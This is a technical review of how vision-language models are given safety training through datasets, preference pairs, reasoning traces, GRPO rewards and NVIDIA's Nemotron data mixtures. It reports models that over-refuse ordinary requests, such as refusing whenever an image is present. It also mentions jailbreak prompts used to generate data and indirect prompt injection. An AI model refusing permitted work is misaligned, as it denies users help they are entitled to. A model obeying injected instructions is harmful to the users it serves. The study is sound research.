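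NVIDIA used several styles of refusal for the text model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and filtered the answers with a safety classifier. According to *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), MIS, a dataset with several images per example, includes reasoning in its answers to try to stop models from defaulting to direct refusals.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which introduces the BeaverTails-V dataset, treats a basic refusal as generally less safe than an answer with a warning and a detailed explanation. This is reasonable if an explanation discourages someone from trying a dangerous idea elsewhere. But it is a choice about how to grade answers and doesn't show that users come to less harm.

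In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI judges the safety of the model's output instead of the intent behind the request. The model helps as far as it safely can, for example by leaving out details that someone could act on. OpenAI found that this improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and made answers more helpful. Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with the earlier o3, which differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments also showed improvements in safety and helpfulness.

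A model can redirect a user while still refusing the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the model's decisions about what to refuse and change only how it refuses, by adding an explanation and a constructive alternative. This seems better than partial help when a user asks the model to find a stranger's address, but a user who asks about mixing cleaning products may only want a safety warning.

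Redirecting answers are harder to produce in bulk. A reviewer can approve a bare refusal at a glance, but has to read a partial answer closely to make sure it doesn't give away the dangerous part. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model inherits the reasoning style and failure modes of its training answers, so their quality matters beyond the decision to refuse. If GPT-4V was too cautious about medical images, a model trained on its answers will probably be too cautious as well.

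### Benign contrast examples

VLGuard pairs each harmless image with a safe request and an unsafe one, but the two can be easy to tell apart. In one published pair, the safe question is about what a woman's expression suggests about her interaction with a musician, and the unsafe one is a request for personal details about the people in the picture.

A benign contrast example is more useful when it resembles the harmful request. For the man with the dog, it might be "He dropped his glove. How can I get it back to him?" This request also involves finding a stranger, but a helpful answer could suggest leaving the glove at the bakery.

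A bigger gap is that every harmful image in VLGuard and HoliSafe comes with a refusal, so a model could fit those examples by refusing whenever a picture looks alarming. It would then refuse to help translate an anti-violence poster, the kind of mistake MOSSBench tests for.

Wu and colleagues use a different kind of contrast, in which the question stays the same and the image changes. For each question $q$ they have an image $m^r$ that makes it unsafe and an image $m^s$ that makes it safe:

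$$\ell(m^r, q) = 1, \qquad \ell(m^s, q) = 0$$

Here $\ell$ is the safety label, where 1 means unsafe. An invented example is the question "What's the quickest way to get this open?" with a picture of either a parking meter's coin box or a jar of pickles. The words are identical, so the model can tell the two cases apart only from the image.

To make these pairs, the team had Qwen3-VL-235B write questions about existing images and discarded any that sounded risky without the picture. An image-editing model then changed each picture so that the right response changed too. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and the team kept a pair only if one version was labeled safe and the other unsafe. This produced 10,115 pairs.

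The team edited some pictures to make them safe and others to make them unsafe. If every unsafe picture had been edited, a model could have learned to spot traces of editing instead of danger.

A model could still fit these pairs by refusing whenever the image looks dangerous. To prevent that, the dataset also needs dangerous-looking images with legitimate requests. ContraSafe-VL has 14,310 safe examples outside the pairs, and any that include such images can serve this purpose. In all, 46% of ContraSafe-VL's examples are safe, compared with about 22% of HoliSafe's training pairs.

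### Safety data without images, and with video

Text-only safety data is easier to collect, and developers already have plenty of it from training language models. Zong and colleagues tested whether it could replace VLGuard. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on each dataset separately, with the same 5,000 ordinary examples added. The text-only data cut the attack success rate on typed AdvBench requests to zero. On harmful requests about safe images, it lowered the rate only from 87.46% to 85.13%, while VLGuard lowered it to 0.90%.

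Text-only refusal examples may carry over better to prompts with images in recent VLMs, which are less affected by the mere presence of an image, at least when the text makes the harm clear. But these examples can't teach a model to recognize dangerous images.

In video, a risk may become clear only from the order of events. *SafeVid* (2025) describes a dataset of about 350,000 question-answer pairs for training video models. Three VLMs described clips from an existing video collection. For each clip, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro went through a list of safety topics and wrote questions meant to provoke unsafe answers. Each question has a safe answer and a rejected one for preference training.

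| Dataset | Size | Source of images | Answers | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 2,000 training images, about 3,000 pairs | Five research datasets | Helpful answers and refusals with reasons | Training an assistant |
| HoliSafe | 4,893 training images, 10,215 pairs | Existing safety datasets and image generators | Helpful answers and refusals with reasons | Training an assistant with a built-in image classifier |
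| ContraSafe-VL | 53,101 examples, including 10,115 contrast pairs | Existing datasets and edited images | A preferred and a rejected answer for each example | Training an assistant |
| SafeVid-350K | About 350,000 question-answer pairs | An existing collection of video clips | A safe and a rejected answer for each question | Training a video assistant |
| SafeAtlas-VL, public release | 1,000,000 annotations on 594,487 training images | The web and image generators | Safe and unsafe responses with labels | Training a guard model |

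### Weaknesses of the data

Models wrote most of the text and many of the labels in these datasets. This saves money and spares people from looking at thousands of disturbing pictures, but it puts the models' mistakes into the data. Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces these mistakes only when the judges make different ones.

Human labels are also imperfect. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a text-only dataset, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labeled each question-answer pair. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe and 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Some of this disagreement is surely about values, so better annotators wouldn't remove it.

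A dataset also reflects the policy of whoever defined its categories. VLGuard's prompt specified questions that GPT-4V could not answer under OpenAI's rules, and one published refusal cites "our usage policy." Another developer that trains on that refusal teaches its model to cite a policy the developer may not have. The rules may also be unsuitable for the developer's product. A hospital might want its assistant to discuss a medical image in detail with a doctor, but VLGuard classifies tailored medical advice as risky behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that policy and culture shape safety judgments, and caution against treating their labels as universal.

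The prompts used to create VLGuard and HoliSafe are in English and contain no instructions to write examples in other languages. SafeAtlas-VL includes images from Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic sources, which should give it a wider range of signs, symbols and settings. But training on an Arabic street scene with an English question doesn't teach a model to recognize a harmful request in Arabic.

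Some of the most serious harms are the hardest to represent. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so developers can't collect them as ordinary training examples. SafeAtlas-VL excluded all images that its filters flagged as showing minors, along with images containing identifiable faces. These exclusions are a sensible way to protect the people pictured, but they also remove ordinary family photographs, which a model needs to learn when a question about a child is harmless.

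Generated images can fill some of these gaps, as they do in HoliSafe for exposed personal data. But they may not look like the blurry phone pictures and screenshots that users upload, and a model could learn to associate the look of a generated image with a particular kind of harm.

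## How do preference pairs, reasoning traces and rewards teach safety?

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning data doesn't include the harmful answers the model should avoid, and it may not identify what in the picture justifies a refusal. The model can therefore learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a picture is present.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this shortcut in models fine-tuned on VLGuard, the supervised dataset from Zong and colleagues. It tested them on MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with either an image that makes it safe or one that makes it dangerous. On the safe cases, the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of the questions without an image, 32.6% with the matching image and 42.2% with a plain white image. Since a white image contains nothing dangerous, the model must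 have learned to refuse partly because an image was there. The effect was weaker in InternVL2.5-8B, which refused 38.0% of the questions without an image and 48.7% with a white one.

The team then kept VLGuard's harmful images and requests but replaced the refusals with answers from a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, which explained why each input was unsafe before giving a safe response. After training on these answers, InternVL2.5-8B handled 88.3% of the safe MSSBench cases correctly, compared with 63.3% after training on the original refusals. But its accuracy on the dangerous cases fell from 60.3% to 35.4%. The model had become less cautious but no better at telling safe cases from dangerous ones, and its average accuracy across the two was almost unchanged.

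Researchers have tried three ways to give the model more information. Preference pairs add a worse answer for comparison, and reasoning traces add the steps from the picture to the answer. With rewards, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

### Preference pairs

Each of the 100,788 items in SPA-VL has a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The dataset groups its 13 harm categories into 6 domains, though the paper's own statistics list 15 categories. The training set has 93,258 items. An invented example in the same format might look like this:

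| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | A parcel on a neighbor's doorstep |
| Question | "How do I take this without her doorbell camera seeing me?" |
| Chosen answer | "I can't help you take her parcel. If it's really yours, ring the bell or call the courier." |
| Rejected answer | "Walk up from the side and keep your hood up." |

The team searched LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images, for pictures that matched each subcategory. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question about each picture. A related Gemini model, given a jailbreak prompt, rewrote each easy question as a harder question and as a statement.

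The answers came from 12 models, counting Gemini with and without a jailbreak prompt as two. The team sorted the models into five groups by how often their answers were unsafe, then drew two answers to each question from different groups. GPT-4V chose the more harmless answer, or the more helpful one if both were equally harmless. It judged each pair once in each order, and the team kept only consistent verdicts.

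The chosen answer in a preference pair is only the better of the two, so it can still be harmful. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe. The chosen answers are also about a fifth longer on average, so a model may partly learn to write longer answers.

#### How DPO uses a pair

DPO minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

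Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a whole answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

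At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training makes the refusal about the parcel twice as likely as before and the advice about the hood half as likely. The difference between the logarithms is then $\log 2 - \log 0.5 = 1.386$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.139, applying $\sigma$ gives 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626.

DPO's loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers in a pair, so it can fall even when both become less likely. This happens, for example, if the refusal becomes half as likely and the harmful advice one-eighth as likely. The model may then give a third answer that nobody has judged.

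Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead uses the pairs to train a reward model, whose scores then guide reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the VLM from moving too far from the original model.

#### Results and dataset size

Both methods sharply reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average ASR on MM-SafetyBench, from 20.5% to 0.6% with DPO and 0.45% with PPO. These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 requests in each of four formats. If so, the two methods differ by one answer out of 672. DPO also lowered ASR on typed AdvBench requests from 98.1% to zero. However, Zong and colleagues had measured an ASR of only 6.45% for the same model on AdvBench, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers prompt and score the model.

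The team repeated the training with different numbers of preference pairs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench and a helpfulness score based on GPT-4's judgments of answers to text-only requests.

| Training pairs | ASR with DPO | ASR with PPO | Helpfulness with DPO | Helpfulness with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 19.94% | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| 1,000 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 58.5 | 58.0 |
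| 5,000 | 4.46% | 10.27% | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 4.32% | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0.45% | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Training on 1,000 pairs had little effect on the attack success rate, while 10,000 pairs produced most of the improvement. But the model saw each pair only once, in batches of eight, so smaller datasets also meant fewer updates, from more than 11,000 in the largest run down to about a dozen in the smallest. Several passes over a small dataset might have worked better than one.

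DPO on 30,000 pairs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.6% when it updated the full language model and connector, but only to 9.8% when it trained small LoRA matrices.

#### Which answers and questions help?

In another test, the team trained on about 10,000 pairs at a time and varied the models that supplied the answers.

| Source of answers | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | AdvBench with forced opening, ASR |
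|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 9.67% | 65.38% |
| Five relatively safe models | 6.55% | 35.00% |
| Five least safe models | 6.70% | 60.77% |
| All 12 models | 2.53% | 6.54% |

DPO needs a contrast between good and bad answers. Pairs from the safest models contain few bad answers, and pairs from the least safe models contain few good ones, so it makes sense that a mixture worked best. But using all 12 models also adds more writing styles, and the test doesn't separate the effect of this variety from that of the wider range of safety.

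Mixing question types helped less. Training on only one type (easy questions, hard questions or statements) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.7% to 3.9% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 2.5% for a mixture of the same size. On AdvBench with the forced opening, training on only statements did slightly better than the mixture, with an ASR of 5.0% compared with 6.5%.

### Separating helpfulness from safety

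A single preference label cannot show that one answer is more helpful while the other is safer. For example, detailed instructions for opening a neighbor's lock may be more helpful than a refusal but less safe. *Safe RLHF-V* therefore labels each pair in its BeaverTails-V dataset twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, so the same answer can be preferred for helpfulness and rejected for safety.

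The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ on the safety labels. The VLM then learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost at or below zero:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

Training multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while answers are too harmful and falls once they meet the limit. The team had to cap it because unrestricted updates could make the model collapse. When the weight was fixed instead, the results depended heavily on its value, and some values produced gibberish.

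GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models, so a win rate of 50% means no change. On the BeaverTails-V test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with both safety and helpfulness labels had win rates of 57.9% for safety and 77.0% for helpfulness. PPO on the safety labels alone reached 95.7% for safety, while DPO on the helpfulness labels alone lowered safety to 23.5%. Training with both labels therefore sacrificed much of the possible safety gain to make the model more helpful. These win rates don't measure how many answers were harmful, since an answer can be safer than the original model's and still be unsafe.

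Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness from a small number of pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model matched 82.2% of the helpfulness labels, but the cost model matched only 54.5% of the safety labels, barely better than guessing. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%.

The paper also criticizes SPA-VL because its images add little to the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of SPA-VL's questions without their images and 10.8% with them. On BeaverTails-V, the rate rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. The increases were much closer for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 18.8 and 21.6 percentage points. Even a blank image can weaken that model's refusals, so its results are weak evidence of whether the images' content mattered.

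### Reasoning traces

Ding and colleagues put reasoning traces in the answers of their Multi-Image Safety (MIS) dataset. Each of its 4,000 training examples has two images and a request that links them. An invented example might show a ladder and an open upstairs window, with the request "How do I use the first to get through the second?" The answer could be:

"The first picture shows a folding ladder and the second an open bedroom window. Climbing in could mean breaking into someone's home, and a fall could cause serious injury. If you're locked out of your own house, a locksmith can help you get in."

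To build the dataset, the team had a language model write harmful requests involving two objects. It replaced the objects' names with references to images of them, which an image generator drew. Examples whose wording still revealed a dangerous intention went into the training set, and those with neutral wording into the test set. The team then prompted InternVL2.5-78B to identify what the images showed, reason about the risk and give a safe response.

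The training objective is the same as in other supervised fine-tuning, so nothing in it checks whether the reasoning is correct.

#### The InternVL2.5-8B experiment

The team fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B on the 4,000 safety examples and 500 ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained one version on text alone and another on answers that GPT-4o rewrote to begin with "I'm sorry." SIUO, in the table below, tests for combined harm.

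| Training data | MIS hard test, ASR | SIUO, safe answers | MSSBench safe cases, accuracy | MSSBench dangerous cases, accuracy | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.51% | 24.85% | 99.67% | 3.00% | 60.47% |
| MIS, text only | 40.39% | 37.72% | 99.00% | 14.67% | 60.53% |
| MIS, "I'm sorry" answers | 0.00% | 68.26% | 43.67% | 72.67% | 59.86% |
| MIS, reasoning traces | 0.20% | 71.26% | 87.67% | 40.00% | 61.30% |

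ASR also fell from 80.12% to 0.24% on the easier MIS test and from 38.8% to 0.6% on FigStep. But the "I'm sorry" answers worked just as well on MIS, where every request is harmful and a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Reasoning made a bigger difference on MSSBench, where the model must also help in safe situations. The reasoning version averaged 63.8% accuracy across the safe and dangerous cases, compared with 58.2% for the "I'm sorry" version. This may understate its performance, because MSSBench marks some helpful answers to safe questions as wrong if they include a warning.

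The images were important. Training on text alone left the attack success rate on the hard MIS test at 40%, even though the requests described the same kinds of danger.

About two-thirds of the 0.83-point average gain on general benchmarks came from MuirBench, which tests questions about several images, so the model may have benefited from practice with that format. Without the 500 ordinary examples, the average gain was only 0.06 points, which suggests that those examples accounted for most of the improvement. The reasoning traces seem to have preserved the model's general ability.

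The method also helped other models, but it wasn't always the best choice. MIS raised MiniCPM-V 2.6's share of safe answers on SIUO from 18.0% to 38.3%, while VLGuard with rewritten answers raised it to 49.7%.

#### Incorrect reasoning can make a model too cautious

A reasoning trace can describe a motive that neither the image nor the text supports. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* by giving Qwen3-VL-4B descriptions of the user's intent with each input. They didn't train the model, so only the added text could change its behavior.

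With descriptions from an existing safety dataset, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. Many of the descriptions assumed the worst, even when an innocent explanation was plausible.

The team then wrote new descriptions that listed the visible evidence, the uncertainties and possible harmless purposes. These raised the share of safe and helpful answers to 41.7%, with refusals at 12.1%. The share fell to 23.3% when the model received descriptions written for other inputs, so the improvement came from accurate details about each case rather than general reminders about safety.

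### Rewards

*SafeGRPO* bases its rewards on SafeTag-VL-3K, a set of 3,000 image-request pairs with separate safety labels for the image, the text and the combination.

The inputs come from VLGuard, SPA-VL and 300 text examples that the team turned into images of text. GPT-5 rated the safety of the image, the text and the combination from 0 to 10, and its confidence in each rating. The team labeled scores of 0 to 3 as unsafe and 7 to 10 as safe, and discarded anything in between or with a confidence below 7. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where a model most needs good judgment.

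During training, the model describes the image, labels the image, the text and the combination, and then answers or refuses. Its reward is

$$R = I_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behavior}})$$

$I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 if the image label is correct and 0.25 if the text label is correct. $R_{\text{behavior}}$ is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and also refuses or answers as it should.

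Take the earlier example of a parent who wants a running game for children on a cracked frozen pond. Suppose the correct labels are "safe" for the image and the text, but "unsafe" for the combination. Four outputs in the required format would get these scores:

| Model's output | $R_{\text{tag}}$ | $R_{\text{behavior}}$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct, refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.04 |
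| Wrongly labels the image unsafe, refuses | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.72 |
| All labels correct, suggests a game on the ice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| Labels the combination safe, suggests a game on the ice | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.53 |

Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the first two outputs have positive advantages and become more likely with training, while the last two have negative advantages and become less likely. The third earns some reward for identifying the danger, but its advantage is still negative because its answer is inconsistent with that conclusion.

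The reward detects refusals by matching phrases, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Its phrase list includes "unsafe," so a response that warns about unsafe ice could count as a refusal even if it goes on to suggest a different game.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score on three sets of jailbreak tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0, and its SIUO score rose from 86.5 to 94.3. These scores are GPT-4o mini's ratings of the answers, which the team converted to a 0–100 scale, so a score of 99 doesn't mean that 1% of the answers were harmful. Refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests changed little, from 21% to 20%.

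#### Why a larger penalty may do nothing

It might seem that developers could make a model safer by increasing the penalty for harmful answers. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows why this can fail with standard GRPO. Suppose a scoring model estimates that two answers to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - (1+\lambda)p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of harm and $\lambda$ sets the extra penalty. Raising $\lambda$ increases the difference between the rewards, but it also increases their standard deviation by the same factor. GRPO divides one by the other, so the answers get advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the value of $\lambda$.

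The model also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. Han therefore started with 598 harmful requests and kept the 130 that the original model answered harmfully only some of the time. The training set combined 120 of these with 200 harmless requests from MOSSBench.

Han aimed to limit harmful answers and needless refusals to 10% each. To stop the penalty from canceling out, Han standardized the helpfulness and safety scores separately before combining them. The scoring model also needed a correction because it estimated a refusal rate of 18% when the labeled rate was 2%. Without the correction, training kept pushing the model to refuse less, even though it already met the refusal limit.

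With both changes, Qwen3-VL-2B gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the held-out test requests, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO. Without the correction to the scoring model, the rate was 7.6%. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, but this test had only 100 questions, all from the same benchmark as the harmless training examples.

### Comparing cost, data and evidence

| Kind of data | Training set | What training requires | Base models tested | Main safety measure |
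|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, *SPA-VL* | 93,258 pairs | Two stored answers per question for DPO; a reward model and new answers for PPO | Mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR |
| Separate preferences, *Safe RLHF-V* | Pairs of answers to about 32,000 prompts | A reward model, a cost model and new answers | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL | Win rate against the original model |
| Reasoning traces, Ding and colleagues | 4,000 safety examples and 500 ordinary ones | One stored answer with reasoning per example | Mainly InternVL2.5-8B | ASR |
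| Rule-based rewards, *SafeGRPO* | 3,000 labeled inputs | Eight new answers per input at each step | Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B Thinking | Safety rating from 0 to 100 |

Preference pairs shift much of the work to data collection. SPA-VL collected answers from 12 models to each of 93,258 questions, more than a million in total, before judging began. DPO then needs no new answers during training. Reasoning traces take less work to collect at this scale, since a large model writes one answer per example, but someone still has to check that the reasoning is sound.

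Reward-based training requires only short, fairly cheap labels, but the model has to generate many answers during training. SafeGRPO generates eight answers per input, each up to 4,096 tokens long. Deng and colleagues found that a GRPO-based baseline took 40.88 hours to train, while their own method took 8.05 hours on matched hardware and used 1,447 safety examples. In their method, the student model generates one answer per input, and a frozen copy, which is also given the description of the user's intent, provides a target for every token. On two pooled safety benchmarks, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

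The main results don't show how the three kinds of data rank, partly because the starting models differed in safety. LLaVA-1.5-7B began with weak safety training, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking already scored 89 out of 100 on jailbreak tests. Even results on MM-SafetyBench aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different subsets of the benchmark and different judges.

*SafeGRPO* comes closest to a direct comparison, training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with rewards, on VLGuard, or on the reasoning traces from Lou and colleagues. All three methods scored between 97.0 and 99.0 on the jailbreak tests, but refusal rates on harmless MOSSBench requests were 95% for VLGuard, 64% for the reasoning traces and 20% for the rewards. These results favor rewards, but VLGuard's short answers are a poor match for a model that normally reasons before it answers. Ding and colleagues adapted VLGuard to a reasoning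 format before using it on another such model, because they expected the original answers could make its behavior collapse.

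## How do released models mix safety, VQA and function-calling data?

NVIDIA has published unusually detailed figures on the training data for its Nemotron vision-language models. Safety examples make up less than 1% of the data in every mixture and stage where NVIDIA counts them. The company has published very little about their effect.

### The mixture for Nemotron Nano V2 VL

NVIDIA released *nemotron-nano-12b-v2-vl* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model, in October 2025, mainly for reading documents such as invoices and manuals. Its model card, a document that describes the model's training data, tests and limits, covers 39,486,703 training samples from 270 datasets. The shares below are each count divided by that total.

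| Type of data | Input | Samples | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Image and text | 34,187 | 0.09% |
| Safety | Text | 57,223 | 0.14% |
| Safety | Video and text | 12,988 | 0.03% |
| All safety data | | 104,398 | 0.26% |
| Function calling | Text | 8,000 | 0.02% |
| Visual question answering (VQA) | Image and text | 8,174,136 | 21% |
| Reading text in images | Image and text | 10,046,902 | 25% |
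| Reasoning | Text | 13,399,223 | 34% |

The VQA row excludes 40,348 samples that NVIDIA built from crawled web images. Including them would not change the rounded share. About one sample in 378 is a safety example, and there are 239 image VQA samples for each safety example with an image.

Safety examples make up 0.74% of the video samples, 0.38% of the text samples and 0.15% of the image samples. The share is lowest for images, even though reading them is the model's main purpose. Still, 34,187 examples is a large number, more than three times as many as HoliSafe has.

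All 8,000 function-calling samples are text, and no row combines function calling with images, so the counts don't show whether the model was trained to make tool calls based on images or to refuse harmful ones.

### Why these counts are not the training proportions

The counts give the size of each dataset, but training can sample some datasets more often than others. If NVIDIA had used every safety example ten times and everything else once, safety data would have made up about 2.6% of the training samples instead of 0.26%.

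The technical report, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, suggests that the real proportions differed from those on the model card. Its training stages include roughly 7.6 million text samples, but the text rows on the model card add up to 14.9 million, so NVIDIA probably used only part of its text data. The first main stage had about 32.5 million samples. If it included every labeled safety example once, those examples made up about 0.32% of that stage.

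In the second main stage, which taught the model to handle longer inputs, NVIDIA also reused 25% of the first stage's data because this gave a good balance between training time and accuracy. The company doesn't specify whether it reused safety examples at the same rate.

The labels may also miss some safety examples, so the true number could be higher than 104,398. About 6.5 million samples in the first main stage came from the training data of the underlying language model, and NVIDIA lists tool use and safety among their topics. The card may count some of these under text reasoning. NVIDIA also mentions private datasets "for safety alignment or VQA on invoices," but its table of private data has no safety row.

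The function-calling count has a similar problem. NVIDIA names two sources, Glaive function calling and xLAM-60K. Judging by its name, xLAM-60K has about 60,000 examples, far more than the 8,000 on the card, so NVIDIA either used a small part of these datasets or counted the rest elsewhere.

Under NVIDIA's square-averaging scheme, an answer's total weight grows with the square root of its length, so a 100-token refusal counts a tenth as much as a 10,000-token reasoning trace. If every token had equal weight, the refusal would count a hundredth as much.

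### What the model trained on last

After the first two main stages, NVIDIA found that the model had become much worse at LiveCodeBench, a programming test, even though the mixture included text reasoning data meant to preserve such skills. The company responded by adding a stage of one million code reasoning samples, followed by a stage of about 74,000 very long text samples.

Here the developer noticed that image training had damaged an older skill and repaired it with more data. Image training could also have weakened refusals, and training on code alone could have weakened them further, since harmless fine-tuning data can undo safety training. But *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* sorts its 45 multimodal benchmarks into seven categories, none of which covers safety, so a loss of safety could have gone unnoticed in those tests.

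### Safety data by stage in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA's next model in the series, released in April 2026, also accepts audio. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* describes seven stages of supervised fine-tuning and breaks down the data for several of them. In the table below, "none listed" means that NVIDIA gives no separate count of safety examples for that stage.

| Stage | Main content | All samples | Safety samples | Safety share of samples | Safety share of tokens |
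|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Images, training only the connector | 9.35 million | None listed | | |
| 1 | Images, video and text | 86.3 million | None listed | | |
| 2 and 3 | Audio | 301.2 million | None listed | | |
| 4 | All kinds of input | 30.5 million | 9,000 with images and 14,000 text-only | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 5 | Longer inputs, especially video | 6.08 million | 45,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 | Very long documents | 623,000 | None listed | | |

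In Stage 4, the image and text safety examples each account for about 0.02% of the tokens. The 68,000 listed safety samples make up only 0.016% of the 434 million samples in the whole run, but that figure is misleading because most of the 434 million belong to the two audio stages, when the language model was frozen and training could not weaken its ability to refuse.

Stage 1 is harder to interpret. It builds on the first main stage of Nemotron Nano V2 VL, with the text portion replaced by data from the text model Nemotron 3 Nano. Both sources include safety examples, so Stage 1 may too.

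The token shares also need careful reading because NVIDIA's totals include prompt tokens, which the model reads but isn't trained to reproduce. An image takes up at least 256 tokens, and a safety example with an image averages only about 1,100, so a substantial part of each example is input. The refusal or other answer may be short.

#### The safety data added in Stage 5

The safety share of samples rose about tenfold from Stage 4 to Stage 5, because the number of safety samples roughly doubled while the total number of samples fell to a fifth. NVIDIA writes that it added the safety data from its text model Nemotron 3 Super to improve coverage.

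The prompts for that text model came partly from four existing collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. NVIDIA also generated prompts to test for needless refusals, demographic bias and the copying of copyrighted text. Some covered indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

For each prompt, NVIDIA used the harm category and several small classifiers to choose a type of response, such as refusing with a brief explanation, providing a helpline number, or answering only the harmless part of the request. For instance, if a user asks for a summary of an email containing hidden instructions, the model should summarize the email without following them. NVIDIA then generated a short reasoning trace about the prompt's safety and an answer consistent with it, and removed any response that a moderation classifier flagged.

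These answers are more varied than the refusals in many image datasets. But they were written for a text model, so they can't teach the vision-language model to recognize a dangerous picture. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the Stage 5 safety examples have images. It may have kept all 9,000 from Stage 4, kept only some or dropped them.

Long visual documents make up 91% of the tokens in the Stage 6 data. Its 63,000 ordinary text samples might include some safety examples, but NVIDIA doesn't list any separately.

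### What the reinforcement learning stages add

After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA used preference training and then four rounds of reinforcement learning: one on text, one on images, one on several kinds of input, and a second on text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, these stages were meant to improve instruction following, reasoning and safety alignment for text, images and video.

Little of the image data described matches the safety aim. The preference stage marks answers to vision tasks as correct or incorrect. The image round has about 74,000 prompts on charts and documents, math and science, games, VQA, and finding where to click on a screen. Automatic checks compare each answer with a known string, number, letter or screen position, so they cannot detect whether an answer is harmful.

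The multimodal training round has about 120,000 prompts. NVIDIA lists five automatic checks, which cover multiple choice, text matching, math, screen positions and speech recognition. It also gives the share of prompts each one handles, and these add up to 100%, so none are left for a separate safety judge.

Safety rewards could still have come from the two text rounds, which reuse reinforcement learning data from Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super. These rounds update only the language model, which also processes the images, so any safety improvement might carry over to image inputs better than it did in LLaVA. NVIDIA doesn't report testing this.

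#### Teaching the model to abstain

Both rounds with images include prompts that the model should decline to answer because the image doesn't provide enough evidence. The round on several kinds of input has about 4,000 of these, or 3% of its prompts. Some have no answer, and others pair an image with a question that doesn't match it.

An invented example is a photograph of a receipt with the bottom torn off and the question "How much did lunch cost?" The model should reply that the total is missing. A mismatched prompt might pair a picture of a bicycle with the question "What color is the boat?"

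The model writes 16 answers to each prompt and is trained on them with an adapted version of GSPO, a method related to GRPO. Suppose 4 of the 16 correctly abstain and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 invent a price and get 0. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when fewer answers in its group are correct.

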